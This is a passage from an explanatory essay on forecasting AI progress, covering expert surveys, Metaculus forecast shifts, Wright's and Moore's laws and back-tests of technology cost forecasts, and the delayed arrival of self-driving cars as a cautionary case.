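People were predicting human-level AI long before these surveys. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions, more than a third of which placed AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. That range is convenient for predictors because it is close enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few people will remember a wrong prediction.

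Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, so the finding is not a reason to ignore experts.

The latest AI Impacts date, 2042, was 17 or 18 years away when respondents gave it, which is within the suspicious range. But if researchers were just choosing a comfortable distance, the date should have moved about a year later every year. Between 2016 and 2024 it moved 19 years earlier, so they were responding to something, though perhaps too much or too little.

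Users of the forecasting website Metaculus can revise their estimates at any time. Sarma and colleagues note that by 2025 the expected wait for AGI there had fallen from 50 years to five, even on questions that require skill in robotics. That implied AGI around 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must pass a demanding set of tests, and August 2028 for a weaker version. The forecast for the demanding version had therefore moved about two years later, after a year in which measured capability rose quickly.

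Extending the earlier fall in the forecasts as if it were a trend in AI would be a mistake. Forecasters who already know that next year's evidence will bring their date forward should bring it forward now. A good forecast can move in either direction, and a long run of moves in one direction suggests that forecasters were slow to use what they knew.

Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts that could show how accurate its methods are. Data on the cost of manufactured goods are much more plentiful.

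### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of building an aeroplane fell as manufacturers built more of them. *Wright's law* generalises this to other products: each doubling of cumulative production, meaning all the units ever made, reduces the cost of a unit by the same percentage. As a formula,

c = a × x^(−b),

where c is the cost per unit, x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.322, this factor is 0.8, so the cost falls by 20 percent.

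Suppose the cost of a battery falls 20% each time a factory doubles the total number it has made. If the millionth battery costs $100, the two-millionth should cost $80 and the four-millionth $64. Each further 20% reduction therefore requires the factory to make as many batteries as it has made in its whole history. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) mentions Ford's Model T as a product whose cost followed this kind of pattern well for a time.

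The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of production. The two give the same forecast if cumulative production also grows by a fixed percentage every year. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling lowers the cost by 20 percent, the cost falls by about 10.6 percent a year. Under either rule, a $100 product would cost about $51 after six years.

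Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If cumulative production slows to doubling every four years, Wright's law predicts $72 after six years, while Moore's law still predicts $51. A forecaster who believes Wright's law therefore has to forecast sales first, which makes a market quantity an input to a technical forecast.

Wright's law doesn't establish that production causes costs to fall. Manufacturers learn by making things, and large factories can be cheaper to run per unit, but lower prices also increase sales. If research lowers costs and customers respond by buying more, cost and production will follow Wright's law even if manufacturers learn nothing from production. Subsidising production would then reduce costs less than the formula suggests.

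### Testing the rules on past costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six such formulas in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production data for 62 technologies. At each point in a series, they fitted the formulas to the earlier data, forecast the later costs, and measured the error. This back-test covered many more cases than the one in the previous section. According to results quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law made the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the logarithmic error, a measure of how far off a forecast is in proportion to the cost, grew by about 2.5 percent for each additional year ahead.

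The rules performed so similarly because they agree when production grows exponentially, as it had for most of the technologies. A later back-test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was only slightly better. It seemed to have an advantage at the longest forecast horizons, but few forecasts reached that far.

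These results support the use of market evidence less than the slight advantage of Wright's law suggests. When a technology's production is growing steadily, a forecaster can extend the cost trend without market data. Production data become useful when growth is about to change, but there are few past cases on which to test this.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied how much confidence to place in a cost trend. They used 53 technologies and treated each cost as a random walk with drift, so that every year it changes by a constant average percentage plus a random shock. In the simplest version, the shocks in different years are unrelated. The typical error of a forecast is then

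K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the average. The error is on a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional differences. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the average, a mistake that repeats every year and so grows faster with distance.

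| Years ahead | Error with 5 years of past data | Error with 20 years of past data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 3.9 K |

Farmer and Lafond's full model allows one year's shock to affect the next. They tested it by making forecasts from past data, and found that the errors for many technologies and forecast horizons fitted a single distribution after adjusting for each technology's volatility. A forecaster can therefore estimate the likely error in advance.

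The same arithmetic gives a sense of how uncertain the ECI trend is. The index began to rise faster in April 2024, so a forecast based only on the newer trend has barely three years of data behind it. With m = 3, a five-year forecast has about three times the error of a one-year forecast, and more than 60 percent of the five-year variance comes from not knowing the average rate. The calculation also assumes that this rate stays constant, which the 2024 change makes doubtful.

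### Experts against formulas

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (2021), Meng, Way and colleagues took experts' earlier cost forecasts for six energy technologies and made their own with versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, using only data available at the time. They then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

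The formulas' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market changes had probably altered the energy sector in ways that older data could not reflect.

Experts made a similar mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's AI surveys. Six technologies and a few AI questions are too few to prove a general rule, but they suggest that experts should have a specific reason to depart from a well-measured trend, especially when forecasting slower progress. Forecasts that extended METR's original seven-month doubling time were wrong in the same way as the energy formulas.

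### How much of this applies to AI

Computing hardware is the part of AI that most resembles these technologies. Companies make chips in large numbers, so a forecaster can relate their cost to cumulative production, and cheaper chips let developers train larger models. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey considered how halving various inputs, such as funding, research effort or the fall in computing costs, would have affected AI progress over the previous decade. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress the most. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, so the ranking is only rough.

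Wright's law is about the cost of making something, which even for chips can differ from the price for years, because a shortage can increase the seller's margin. Someone who fitted the law to H100 rents in early 2026, when strong demand was pushing them up, would have wrongly concluded that chip makers were becoming less efficient.

Predicting a new ability is different from predicting the cost of an existing technology. A solar panel that costs half as much still produces electricity, which forecasters already know how to measure. Nobody has built an Automated Coder, so it has no past costs to extrapolate, and forecasters cannot tell from the falling costs of existing models how much computation it will need. The closest equivalent to a cost series is Ho and colleagues' estimate of how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of capability is falling. Forecasters can use that rate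 to help predict when today's abilities will become cheap, but they need another argument to connect it with abilities that models lack.

The cost studies also rely on technologies that lasted long enough for someone to record their costs. Products that failed early left little data, although a forecaster would have wanted to foresee those failures. Davidson's most trusted reference class had the same flaw. Farmer and Lafond's error estimates therefore suit an established product, such as a computer chip, better than a kind of AI that may not work.

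### Self-driving cars

Companies promised self-driving cars, for example, long before the technology was ready. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

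None of these happened on time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024. Waymo reported more than 250,000 paid trips a week in April 2025, in a few American cities. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin that June, in a small number of cars with an employee on board.

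Demonstrations had made the remaining work look smaller than it was. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is at least that safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, because the chance of driving that far without one at the human rate is e^(−3), or 5 percent. A successful drive across the country, which is less than 3,000 miles, shows that the car can handle most of what happens on a road but gives almost no evidence about the rare events that cause deaths.

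Investors put billions of dollars into self-driving vehicle companies that later closed or sold their technology. They either believed the companies' promises or were willing to take the risk, so their investment was not an independent check on those promises. Paid trips without a driver would have been a far better guide. There were almost none until 2020, and although their later growth showed that the technology worked in some places, the original forecasts were still badly wrong about scale.

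Such a long delay is less likely in programming, because a developer can run code before relying on it, discard a bad attempt and try again, whereas a self-driving car has to respond correctly the first time. This helps explain why coding agents spread so quickly once they became reliable enough. An agent that operates a power station or treats patients without supervision is more like a self-driving car, because one rare mistake can outweigh thousands of successes.
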